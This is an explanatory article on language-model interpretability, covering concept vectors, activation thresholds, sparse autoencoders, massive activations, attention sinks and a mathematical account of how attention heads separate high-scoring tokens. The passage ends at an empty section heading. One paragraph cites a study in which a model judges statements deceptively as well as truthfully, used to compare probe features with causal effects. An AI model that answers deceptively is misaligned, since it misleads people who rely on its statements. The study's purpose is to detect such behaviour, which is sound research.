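# Which tokens to inspect when explaining how a language model uses a concept

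## Tokens, concept vectors and activation scores

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by looking inside them. In a large language model, researchers mostly examine vectors. The model turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token, or small piece of text. Researchers search the space of these vectors for directions that correspond to a concept a person would recognise, such as anger in a message or a counterclaim in an essay. They can then use a direction to score every token for the concept. The scores can differ widely within one sentence, and nobody can read all of them across a corpus of millions of words, so an explanation of how the model handles the concept always relies on a selection of tokens.

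### One vector per token

A token is the unit of text on which a language model operates. It can be a whole word or a piece of a word (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), and punctuation marks are usually tokens as well. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the list has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

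The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer contains an attention block followed by a feedforward block. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector that is already there:

vector after attention = vector before the layer + attention update

vector after the layer = vector after attention + feedforward update

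*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this additive view, in which the running sum for one token is called the "residual stream". A token therefore has a different vector after every layer, so any statement about "the vector for *furious*" must specify the layer.

The feedforward block processes each token's vector on its own. Attention brings in the rest of the text. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. For a given token i, a head compares the vector of that token with its own and all earlier vectors and converts the results into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. It then multiplies each vector xⱼ by a learned matrix W and adds up the products in proportion to the weights:

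update for token i = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all j ≤ i

Elhage and colleagues describe this as the movement of information from one token's residual stream to another's. No other operation in a standard transformer moves information between positions, as *Sightline* (2026) points out. (Hybrid models, in which state-space layers take the place of some attention layers, are an exception.)

The condition j ≤ i applies to decoder-only models, such as GPT. In a sentence that begins "She was furious", the vector at "She" holds nothing about the word "furious" at any layer, because no attention head can carry information from later tokens to earlier ones. Tokens after "furious" can pick it up, but in the early layers this has hardly happened yet. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) notes that information about a concept sits mainly at the tokens that describe it until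 the model has propagated it to other positions. In later layers, a neutral word may carry some trace of the anger that came before it.

### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in the model's internal space that represents a human-understandable concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) traces the hypothesis that such directions exist back to arithmetic on word vectors in 2013, and cautions that a single vector may give only a coarse picture of a concept.

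Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, define the activation score of a token as the dot product of its vector z with the concept vector v:

s = z·v = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_d v_d

In three dimensions, for example, z = (2, −1, 3) and v = (1, 0, 0.5) give a score of 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. A large positive score means the token's vector points along the concept direction. Goldberg and colleagues interpret a negative score as the concept's absence or opposition to it. The score grows with the length of either vector, so a score of 3.5 for anger at one layer is not comparable with a score of 3.5 for joy at another.

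There are two common ways to build v from labelled examples. The simpler one takes the mean of the vectors of all positive examples. This works well only after centring, which means subtracting the average vector of a large mixed sample, because token vectors share a large common component. Without centring, the mean of the angry examples would mostly be what angry and calm text have in common. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses the other method, which subtracts the mean of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones.

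In a large recent application from Anthropic, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who experience one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the model's vectors over the tokens of each story from the 50th onwards, reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. They then averaged the results over all stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.

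The other way to find a concept vector is to train a linear separator, a classifier that uses a flat boundary to separate positive examples from negative ones. The concept vector is the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Goldberg and colleagues use a boundary that passes through the origin, so a token's score is proportional to its signed distance from the boundary.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose that most of the angry examples are hotel reviews. Their mean then points partly towards anger and partly towards hotels. If the negative examples include calm hotel reviews, a separator will tend to drop the hotel part because it does little to distinguish the classes. But if all the negative examples are weather reports, "hotel" separates the classes as well as "angry" does. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) warns of such shortcuts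 for separators in models that process images as well as text. Vectors built from means can also pick up unrelated content. Sofroniew and colleagues found that matters unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the scores on their vectors, and they removed the main directions of variation that they measured in emotionally neutral transcripts. A concept vector is named after the examples used to build it, so its name does not show that the direction represents that concept.

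### Directions found without labels

Researchers can also start from directions that the model learned during training. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single value inside the feedforward block. This value equals g(x·w), where x is the token's vector, w is a learned direction and g is a fixed non-linear function. A neuron's value is therefore an activation score with g applied to it, though nobody chose w to represent a particular concept. Often a neuron doesn't correspond to a single concept because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

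Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network, trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few active components at a time. From a token's vector z it computes a long list of non-negative numbers fⱼ, and it reconstructs the vector as

ẑ = b + Σ fⱼ dⱼ

where b is a constant vector and each dⱼ a learned direction. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ, in the basic form that *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity, and it drives most of the fⱼ to zero. Each dⱼ is a sparse autoencoder feature, and fⱼ is its activation at that token. For scale, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses autoencoders with about 16,000 features for vectors of 2,304 dimensions, of which roughly 100 are active on an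 average token.

A concept vector gives every token some score, however small. A sparse autoencoder feature is usually exactly zero on most tokens, so deciding what to do with weak scores is a different problem for each. Some features are active more often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines features active on more than 10 per cent, or even 50 per cent, of all tokens.

Features come without names, so to compare them with labelled concepts, Goldberg and colleagues match each concept to the feature that best detects it on a validation set. This matching step uses labels.

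### Thresholds and errors

We need a measure to say what detects a concept best. A threshold turns each score into a yes or no, with yes for scores at or above it. Researchers often set the threshold at a quantile. The 0.98 quantile of a set of scores is the value that 98 per cent of them do not exceed. If this quantile is 1.5 for tokens from texts without any anger, a threshold just above 1.5 gives a yes for at most 2 per cent of those tokens.

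Take 100 texts, 20 of which express anger. A detector flags 16 texts, and 12 of the 16 really are angry.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are correct: 12/16 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of angry texts that the detector finds: 12/20 = 0.60.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67.

Lowering the threshold can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, and it usually lowers precision. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It ignores the 76 calm texts that the detector correctly left unflagged, which is useful when a concept is rare. The same scores can be calculated for tokens instead of texts, but the results are not interchangeable, because a detector can flag every angry text based on one word and still miss nearly all the tokens in the angry passages.

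### Eight tokens and three questions

Here is an invented sentence, with invented scores for an anger vector at one layer of a decoder-only model.

| She | was | furious | when | the | parcel | came | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Which tokens a reader should look at depends on what they want to know. The obvious choice here is "furious", the only peak in the example. Goldberg and colleagues find that few tokens score well above the rest in real data too.

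The token "furious" may well be enough to show whether the concept is present in the text, but its score of 4.0 has to be compared with scores from other texts. If tokens in calm texts regularly reach 4.0, the score is not evidence of anger. The reader needs the scores for this text, a threshold derived from other, labelled texts, and a rule for combining the eight scores into one.

The labels also need care. An annotator may well mark the whole sentence as angry, which makes "She" an in-concept token (a token inside a passage that expresses the concept), even though its vector cannot contain anything about the word "furious". Calm tokens near an angry passage may also be labeled out-of-concept when attention may have carried information about the anger into them. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this second problem by drawing out-of-concept tokens only from texts in which the concept does not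 occur.

We can't tell what the direction means from this sentence alone, because a vector for anger would produce these scores, and so would a vector for strong adjectives of any kind. To tell them apart, one has to go through a corpus and compare the scores at "livid" and "seething" with those at "ecstatic" and "enormous". The sample has to contain tokens from many texts, including tokens with low scores, because a claim that the direction stands for anger is also a claim about where its scores should be low.

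The anger scores in the table don't show whether the model uses anger to produce its output. Suppose the model is to continue the sentence. It computes the next token from the final-layer vector at the last position, "late", where the anger score in the table is only 0.3. A head in a later layer may still copy the anger information from "furious", or an earlier head may already have copied it to "late" along a direction that this concept vector doesn't pick up. Anger may also play no part, and the model would have put a full stop after any sentence of this shape. The table is consistent with all three possibilities, so a researcher has to test them by changing the vector at a chosen position, running the rest of the model and comparing the outputs. The positions worth changing aren't necessarily the ones with high scores.

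A model's internal vectors can contain information that the model doesn't use, which is an old problem in the field. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how research with probes, which are classifiers trained on these vectors, flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in them. They think researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

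How accurately a probe can read a concept from a single token doesn't always match that token's effect on the output, and the clearest demonstration comes from image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count very accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping in vectors from another image at those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe recovered little, but the swap flipped the prediction. Picking tokens by probe accuracy would therefore have selected the wrong ones for explaining the output.

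Evidence from text points the same way, though it concerns features rather than positions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a language model judging factual statements truthfully or deceptively. It ranked the same sparse autoencoder features twice, once by their weight in a probe and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Many features with a high weight in the probe had little effect on the choice. A smaller set influenced both the probe and the choice, so a probe can help identify what the model uses but is not sufficient on its own.

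Researchers who care about all three questions take a separate sample for each. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the meaning of their emotion vectors by searching a large collection of documents for the passages that activated them most strongly. To see which emotion concepts a user's message had evoked, they always measured activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", immediately before the reply. The colon has no emotional meaning, but it comes after the whole message and can therefore hold information about all of it.

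To test whether the model uses the emotion vectors, they had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and computed an Elo rating for each activity, which measures how often it wins. They then added an emotion vector at the tokens naming half of the activities and had the model choose again. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. This shows that adding the vectors can change the model's choices, but not how much the model relies on them without that intervention. They chose these tokens because they named the options, regardless of their activation scores.

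## How concept evidence is spread across tokens

In the invented sentence about the late parcel, one token had a high anger score and the other seven stayed close to zero. To check whether real texts follow this pattern, researchers need texts in which someone has marked where a concept occurs, so that they can compare scores inside the marked passages with scores from texts that lack the concept. Goldberg and colleagues made this comparison on four text datasets and four image datasets.

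### Models, datasets and labels

The vectors came mainly from three models. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct is a chat model from Meta that accepts text and images, Qwen3-Embedding-4B converts text into vectors for uses such as search, and CLIP ViT-L/14 is an image model trained to match pictures with captions. In an image, a token is a small patch. Goldberg and colleagues sampled each model at six to nine of its layers. Llama is the only one of the three used to write text, and most of the detailed measurements come from it.

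| Dataset | Material | Samples | Concepts | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | essays by US students in grades 6–12 | 8,868 | 2 (counterclaim, rebuttal) | a passage of the essay |
| El Capitan | customer reviews of an Apple operating system | 2,232 | 9, such as speed and download | a sentence |
| GoEmotions, augmented | Reddit comments | 5,427 | 14 emotions | the original comment, inside added text |
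| iSarcasm, augmented | tweets | 1,734 | 1 (sarcastic) | the original tweet, inside added text |
| COCO | everyday scenes | 5,000 | 29 | the outline of an object |
| Pascal | objects and their parts | 4,503 | 83 | the outline of an object or part |
| OpenSurfaces | materials and surfaces | 3,578 | 26 | the outline of a surface |
| CLEVR | computer-generated single objects | 1,000 | 6 colours and shapes | the outline of the object |

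GoEmotions and iSarcasm originally had one label for each whole comment or tweet, which didn't show where in the text the concept occurs. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write neutral sentences around the original text and treated the original text as the labelled span, which they warn may introduce artefacts. Only PERSUADE and El Capitan have human labels inside naturally occurring text, and together they cover eleven concepts. The evidence from images is much broader.

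For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues pooled the scores of all in-concept tokens and, separately, the scores of out-of-concept tokens, which came from samples without the concept. They set a threshold at the 98th percentile of the out-of-concept scores and counted how many in-concept tokens exceeded it. If a concept vector were unrelated to its concept, about 2 per cent of in-concept tokens would exceed the threshold, the same share as among out-of-concept tokens.

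### A long tail and a large overlap

The OpenSurfaces images show the pattern most clearly. At every layer, the out-of-concept scores form roughly a bell curve around zero, and in the early layers the in-concept scores largely overlap with it. The share of in-concept tokens above the threshold grows with depth until it levels off in the middle layers. The average share peaks at about 0.4, which is twenty times the chance rate, but around six in ten labelled patches still fall below the threshold, while some patches in unrelated pictures exceed it.

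Most in-concept scores fall within the range of the out-of-concept scores, but a minority are far higher and form a tail. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this to attention, which in their theory widens gaps between scores that are already high. In one COCO photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, many patches of the car score no higher than the background, and the patches showing the dog score fairly high for "person" as well as for "animal". Only the very highest scores separate the concepts in the picture from those that are absent.

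Goldberg and colleagues describe most in-concept tokens as "largely indistinguishable" from out-of-concept ones, which slightly overstates what the count shows. A token just below the threshold still scores higher than nearly 98 per cent of out-of-concept tokens. That is some evidence for the concept, but the count doesn't distinguish this token from one that scores zero.

The tail is useful only if it reaches most samples that contain the concept. In OpenSurfaces, most images that contain a concept have at least one in-concept token above the bar. Chance could explain part of this, because a large region has many tokens that could clear the bar. If every token had an independent 2 per cent chance of clearing it, a region of 50 tokens would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one such token (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a region of 100 tokens would have an 87 per cent chance. Neighbouring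 tokens are not independent, so the real chance rate is probably lower. Coverage still has to be compared with samples that lack the concept, as a detection test does.

Text shows the same pattern more weakly. The share of in-concept tokens above the threshold is generally lower than for images and grows less with depth, though many texts still have at least one token above it. In a GoEmotions comment labelled for joy, a few tokens have extremely high scores, but many others inside the labelled span score within the range of out-of-concept tokens, both in the same text and across the dataset, so no single threshold could recover the span.

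Goldberg and colleagues also counted SuperActivators, the tokens above a high threshold chosen separately for each concept. In all datasets, most samples with a concept have no more than about one SuperActivator for every five in-concept tokens. This low proportion follows largely from how they set the threshold. If 10 per cent of the in-concept tokens in the validation data exceed it, about 10 per cent will in similar new texts. The more informative result is that strict thresholds detected the concepts best, which is why the researchers chose them.

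### Depth and position

The in-concept tail separates fastest in the early and middle layers, but the best layer for detecting a concept usually comes later. For image concepts in Llama, this layer is most often 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. The best layers for text concepts vary more, and some are much earlier, so a layer that works for one text concept may work poorly for another.

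At every layer, concepts are best detected from a small share of their tokens. For each layer and concept, Goldberg and colleagues varied the tail fraction δ, the share of in-concept tokens that pass the threshold, to find which value gave the best detection. The best value was 30 per cent or less for most concepts, and 50 per cent or more for almost none. It was smallest in the early layers and rose in later layers to between 10 and 30 per cent for images and about 10 per cent for text.

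A token might score high because of its position rather than its meaning. The researchers checked this by plotting the positions of SuperActivators in Llama and found no such bias. In El Capitan and GoEmotions, SuperActivators occur somewhat more often near the start when tokens are counted from the beginning, mostly because short texts have no late positions. When the researchers divided each position by the length of the text, the distribution became much more even. The way the GoEmotions texts were built also contributes, because it put the emotional comment first about half of the time.

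These plots show where SuperActivators occur in the whole text. They cannot show whether SuperActivators favour a certain part of the labelled span, such as its last words, where a decoder-only model has already processed most of the passage.

### What a span label counts

The share of in-concept tokens above the bar depends on which tokens count as in-concept. A span label includes every word of the span, including "the" and "of", as well as the commas. In one GoEmotions text, a neutral sentence about recycling is followed by a comment labelled as gratitude: "I didn't know that, thank you for teaching me something today!" All eleven words count as in-concept. But Llama is a decoder-only model, so it processes the first four without having seen "thank you", as with "She" in the parcel sentence. Low gratitude scores on those four words would be correct, but the measurement would count them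 as in-concept tokens below the bar.

Suppose that 30 of 100 in-concept tokens exceed the threshold, and that 50 of the 100 are function words that behave exactly like out-of-concept tokens. About one of those 50 will exceed the threshold by chance, so about 29 of the 50 content words, or 58 per cent, must exceed it. The same data would then support saying both that most in-concept tokens look ordinary and that most of the content words among them stand out.

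However, labels are unlikely to explain the whole overlap. An outline around a wooden table contains few patches unrelated to wood, although patches at the edge may be mixed. This problem should therefore affect images much less, but the average share in OpenSurfaces is still about 0.4. The size of the effect in text is unknown. Shares are lower in text, as we would expect if its labels are looser, but text and images differ in too many other ways to treat the difference as an estimate of the labelling error.

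Errors in the out-of-concept samples can also matter, because the bar depends on only the top 2 per cent of their scores. If annotators missed a concept in a few of these samples, the tokens that express it could make up much of that top 2 per cent and raise the bar. A smaller share of in-concept tokens would then score above it.

A better test would compare content words and function words within the same spans. Benchmarks have begun to include tools for this. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 methods of combining token vectors in passages of 300 to 500 tokens, and some methods use grammatical analysis to keep only the words likely to carry the concept. Other studies still select tokens coarsely. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) pools only the tokens that carry the concept, but for sentiment it pools the whole review.

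Leaving out all function words would also be an error, because attention can move information about a concept to a comma or a "the". For example, Sofroniew and colleagues used a colon token to read the emotions evoked by a user's message. Human labels mark where a reader finds the concept in the text, but the model may store the information elsewhere.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

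Some tokens have vectors with extreme values whatever the text is about. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) is the first systematic study of these values. "Activation" here means a single entry of a token's vector, not the activation score for a concept. A model's hidden representation of a text typically contains fewer than ten massive activations, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) puts their size at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude. They occur in the same few dimensions each time, which are 788, 1384 and 4062 in the Llama model it examines.

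Massive activations occur most often at the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary developed them when placed first. The token's meaning has almost no effect. A first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This moves its vector towards a direction that triggers the massive values. Full stops and line breaks can behave similarly, because many attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

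Massive activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge within one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a single entry in the input to a feedforward block, which triggers them once its value is extreme enough. *House of Cards* (2024) describes how they shrink again near the last layer. Most of the layers at which researchers read concept scores lie between the layer where these activations emerge and the layers where they shrink.

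One very large entry in the first token's vector can dominate its concept score. If a concept vector has length 1 and 4,096 entries of equal size, each entry is 1/64 or −1/64. An unrelated token whose entries have a typical size of 1 will usually score somewhere around −1 to 1, but a first token with one entry of 3,000 gets about 47 or −47 from that entry alone. The first token would therefore have the highest score in every text for some concepts and the lowest for others.

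This would distort the measurements above in several ways.

- In a text of fewer than 50 tokens, the first token makes up more than 2 per cent of the total. In a dataset of such texts, extreme first tokens could lift the 98th percentile to their own level, and hardly any in-concept token would clear it.
- A rule that scores a text by its highest token would return the first token each time. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that taking the maximum is more sensitive to outliers than taking the mean.
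- The concept vector itself can absorb the problem. In texts of 100 tokens, an entry of 3,000 at the first token adds 30 to the mean in that dimension. In texts of 120 tokens, it adds 25. If the angry examples are shorter than the calm ones, the difference of means is 5 in a dimension that reflects only text length.

Massive activations usually occur with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) credits the discovery of sinks to a 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues. In LLaMA2-7B, attention from layer 3 onwards goes mostly to the two tokens with massive activations. As a sink, the first token draws attention but passes on little content because its value vectors, from which attention heads copy information, are much smaller than those of other tokens. Its massive activations therefore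 mainly distort its own score.

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the output of the first feedforward block at the first token of LLaMA3 8B. The massive activations disappeared, and no attention sink formed at any depth. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an experiment in which a change to training suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. The comparison of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama in *Transient Reserves* suggests that the causal link depends on the architecture. This matters for concept scores because a model without massive activations may still have sinks, so looking for tokens that receive a lot of attention is not a reliable way to find the extreme vectors.

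The simplest remedy is to divide every token's vector by its own length. In the example, this reduces the first token's score from 47 to about 0.016 in absolute value, which is typical of an ordinary token after the same step. The first token can still stand out if the concept vector has a large entry in one of the massive dimensions. One can also set those dimensions to zero or to their median for the layer, as *Transient Reserves* does inside the model to study the dimensions' effects.

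Another option is to leave the affected tokens out. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* excludes special tokens, such as the marker that some models place at the start of a text. In a model without such a marker, the first token is an ordinary word that can develop massive activations, so an exclusion rule should cover position as well as token type. Full stops and line breaks need a separate check. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged story vectors from the 50th token onwards, which also excluded the first token, though they did so for a different reason.

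Developers can prevent massive activations by giving the attention blocks explicit bias terms that the model learns in training, but this does not help anyone studying a finished model.

Goldberg and colleagues normalise and centre the vectors of each layer with statistics from the training data. They do not specify the type of normalisation or mention any separate treatment of first tokens. If they divided all vectors in a layer by the same number, the first token would remain as extreme as before. Their results are indirectly reassuring, because the highest score worked well for telling texts with a concept from texts without it. It would have been useless for this if massive activations had regularly produced it, since they are nearly constant from text to text. Anyone using another model can check directly by scoring the same texts with several unrelated concept vectors. A token that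 scores near the top or bottom for all of them probably has an extreme vector, and its score is poor evidence for any of the concepts.

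## Why attention can pull a few tokens away from the rest

As a text or image passes through the layers, a minority of in-concept tokens come to score much higher than the others. Goldberg and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of a single attention head. In the model, the head widens any existing difference in score between two tokens, and under one condition it widens differences fastest among the highest-scoring tokens.

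### A head aligned with one concept

The "QK" matrices of an attention head, W_Q and W_K, determine its attention weights. They turn each token's vector xᵢ into a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xᵢ. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The "OV" matrices determine the content that the head moves from token j to token i.

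Goldberg and colleagues represent a concept by a direction v of length 1. They call a head concept-aligned if both pairs of matrices work along v. In the ideal case they do nothing else:

W_Qᵀ W_K / √d = γ v vᵀ

W_O W_V = λ v vᵀ

The matrix v vᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies along v and discards the rest. With the QK condition, the comparison of tokens i and j reduces to γ sᵢ sⱼ, the product of their two scores times a constant. With the OV condition, token j passes on λ sⱼ v, a step along the concept direction in proportion to its own score. Nothing else in the vectors affects the scores, so one number per token is enough to follow what happens:

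sᵢ′ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ softmax(γ sᵢ sⱼ) sⱼ

- sᵢ is the activation score of token i before the head acts, and sᵢ′ is its score afterwards.
- γ (positive) is how strongly the scores steer attention.
- λ (positive) is how strongly the head writes the concept back into each token.
- Softmax turns the products into positive weights that sum to one. The weight on token j is exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(γ sᵢ sₖ) over all tokens k.

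Each token's new score is therefore its old score plus λ times a weighted average of all the scores. A token with a score of zero weights all tokens equally. A token with a positive score gives more weight to high scores, and a token with a negative score gives more weight to the most negative ones, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

### Why every gap grows

Let A(t) be the average of the scores when the weight on each token j is proportional to exp(t sⱼ). A token with score s receives λ A(γs), so every token follows the same rule:

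T(s) = s + λ A(γs)

As t increases, weight moves from lower scores to higher ones, and A increases. To find how fast, write wⱼ for the weight on token j. It changes at the rate wⱼ(sⱼ − A), which gives

A′(t) = Σ wⱼ (sⱼ − A) sⱼ = Σ wⱼ sⱼ² − A²

This is the variance of the scores under the attention weights, which is positive unless all scores are equal. By the chain rule, the slope of T is 1 plus λγ times this variance, so it is greater than 1 whenever the scores differ.

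The new gap between two tokens a and b is T(sₐ) − T(s_b), which equals the old gap times the average slope of T between their scores:

new gap = (1 + λγ V̄) × old gap

Here V̄ is the attention-weighted variance, averaged over all values of s from s_b to sₐ. The factor is greater than 1 for any pair with different scores, so every gap grows and the tokens stay in the same order. The gaps grow faster when attention is spread over tokens with very different scores than when it is concentrated on tokens with similar scores.

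### When the top pulls away fastest

Growing gaps alone don't produce a tail. If V̄ were the same everywhere, the head would stretch the whole distribution evenly. The slope of T has to increase towards the top, and differentiating once more shows when it does:

T″(s) = λγ² Σ wⱼ (sⱼ − A)³

The sum is the third central moment, a measure of skew. It is positive when a few scores lie far above the weighted average and many lie a little below it. When it is positive, the growth factor increases with the score.

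In this example, one token has a score of 2, one has a score of 1 and eight have a score of 0, with γ = λ = 0.5. For the top token, the weights are proportional to e² ≈ 7.39 for itself, e ≈ 2.72 for the token with score 1, and 1 for each token with score 0. The weighted average is (2 × 7.39 + 2.72) / 18.11 ≈ 0.97. Adding half of that, 0.48, raises the top score to 2.48. The same calculation gives the other scores. The table compares the results with those for a text of only three tokens.

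| Scores before | Scores after | Upper gap | Lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 and eight zeros | 2.48, 1.29 and eight times 0.15 | 1 → 1.20 | 1 → 1.14 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.79, 1.66, 0.50 | 1 → 1.13 | 1 → 1.16 |

The top token starts with the same lead in both cases, but the upper gap grows faster only in the first. In that case, the eight zeros keep the average low, so the score of 2 is the outlier. With a single zero, the scores are symmetric under equal weights, and any positive query shifts weight towards the 2. The zero then becomes the outlier, and the skew turns negative. The top token therefore pulls away fastest only when there are enough low-scoring tokens.

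When the distribution is a bell curve, weights of the form exp(ts) move it sideways without changing its width or shape. The variance is then the same for every query and the skew is zero, so all gaps grow by the same factor and the result is a wider bell curve with no tail. This fits the measurements, in which out-of-concept scores stay roughly bell-shaped while in-concept scores develop a tail. The comparison is loose, however, because attention acts within one text or image, while the measured distributions pool tokens from many.

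### Why the scores even out at great depth

Applying the same head to the ten tokens again and again changes the picture within a few steps.

| Step | Top | Second | Each of the other eight | Upper gap | Lower gap | Second as a share of top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.48 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 52% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.80 | 0.42 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 54% |
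| 3 | 4.87 | 2.90 | 0.95 | 1.97 | 1.95 | 60% |
| 4 | 7.30 | 5.24 | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.92 | 72% |

The upper gap grows faster than the lower one for the first two steps. From the third step on, the lower gap grows faster, and by the fourth the upper gap hardly grows at all. In relative terms, the second token has been catching up since the start.

Attention can pull a few tokens away from the rest because it concentrates on very few tokens. For a token with a positive score sᵢ, Goldberg and colleagues prove that the share of attention going to tokens other than the highest and the lowest is at most (N − 2) exp(−γ sᵢ δ), where N is the number of tokens and δ is the lead of the highest token over the next. With N = 10, γ = 0.5, a score of 10 and a lead of 1, this bound is about 5 per cent. Eventually, nearly all the attention from each token in the upper tail goes to the top token, which adds about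 λ times the top score to each of their scores. If λ = 0.5, scores of 100 and 90 become about 150 and 140. The gap stays at 10, so the relative difference falls from 10 to 6.7 per cent. Each further layer divides the relative difference by 1 + λ.

Earlier mathematical work found similar behaviour without reference to concepts. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies simplified transformers that use the same weights in every layer. It proves that tokens tend to cluster, and that when each token is a single number, the attention weights converge to zeros and ones. It connects this with the observation in the original 2017 transformer paper that a few "leaders" appear in a sequence. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) describes long periods in which the tokens form several clusters before they finally merge.

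A tail of a few clearly separated tokens therefore appears only at limited depth. Goldberg and colleagues place trained models in this early phase, arguing that bulk tokens, whose scores are close to zero, keep spreading their attention widely and so lag behind. Placing trained models there is an inference from the tail still visible in real models, since the theory doesn't say how many layers the phase lasts in any given network.

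### Noise from the rest of the layer

No real head has matrices that work along only one direction. The same layer also contains other heads and a feedforward block (also called an MLP), which can add to a token's concept score or subtract from it. Goldberg and colleagues collect all of this in two error terms. One changes each product γ sᵢ sⱼ inside the softmax by at most Ξ, and the other changes each token's new score by at most E. The gap then follows

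new gap = (1 + λγ V̄) × old gap + R, with |R| ≤ ½ λ (e^(4Ξ) − 1) D + 2E

where D is the distance between the highest and lowest scores, and V̄ now uses the noisy attention weights.

In the ten-token example, λ is 0.5 and D is 2. If Ξ is 0.1, which changes the weights by roughly 10 per cent before they are rescaled to sum to one, R can be as large as 0.25 even when E is zero. The upper gap grew by only 0.20 without noise, so even errors this small could cancel that growth. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly offset one another.

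The limit on R is the same however large the gap between two tokens. A wide gap is therefore more likely to keep growing, while the gap between two tokens with similar scores may stop growing, or the tokens may swap places. This noise disrupts tokens in the bulk more than those in the tail. The skew formula keeps its form, but each token now has its own curve T, so the formula no longer guarantees that one token's gap grows faster than another's.

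### Looking for aligned heads in trained models

The theory is only relevant if trained models contain such heads. On DebugML, a website where they summarise their work for a wider audience, the researchers state the assumption as every layer having at least one aligned head.

Goldberg and colleagues estimated two directions for each concept at each sampled depth, one from the vectors entering the attention block and one from the vectors after its update. Both come from the difference between the means of positive and negative examples, adjusted for how the dimensions vary together. They then used the input direction and each head's matrices to estimate γ, which shows whether tokens that score high on the concept attend more to each other, and λ, which shows whether the head writes the concept back with a positive sign.

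A head might do this for almost any direction. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for 5,000 random directions with the same covariance structure as the model's vectors, and measured how far the concept stood out from them. A head's score was the lower of its scores on γ and λ, so it had to stand out on both. They selected the best head for each concept and depth, and did the same for every random direction, so that searching many heads gave the real concepts no advantage. They also corrected for the number of concepts and depths tested.

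Every concept had at least one significantly aligned head in every model, with a median of six and a maximum of nine. These figures appear to count the depths at which a concept has an aligned head, because the search kept only the best head at each of the six to nine depths sampled per model. The total number of aligned heads could be higher. Aligned heads were most common in the early and middle layers, where the in-concept tail also separates fastest, and became rarer towards the final layers. The text models had somewhat fewer aligned heads than the image models, with more variation between concepts.

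This supports a weaker claim than the equation requires. The heads respond more strongly to the concept direction than to random directions, but they may respond to many other directions too, and the test doesn't show that the concept dominates what they do.

### Removing the heads

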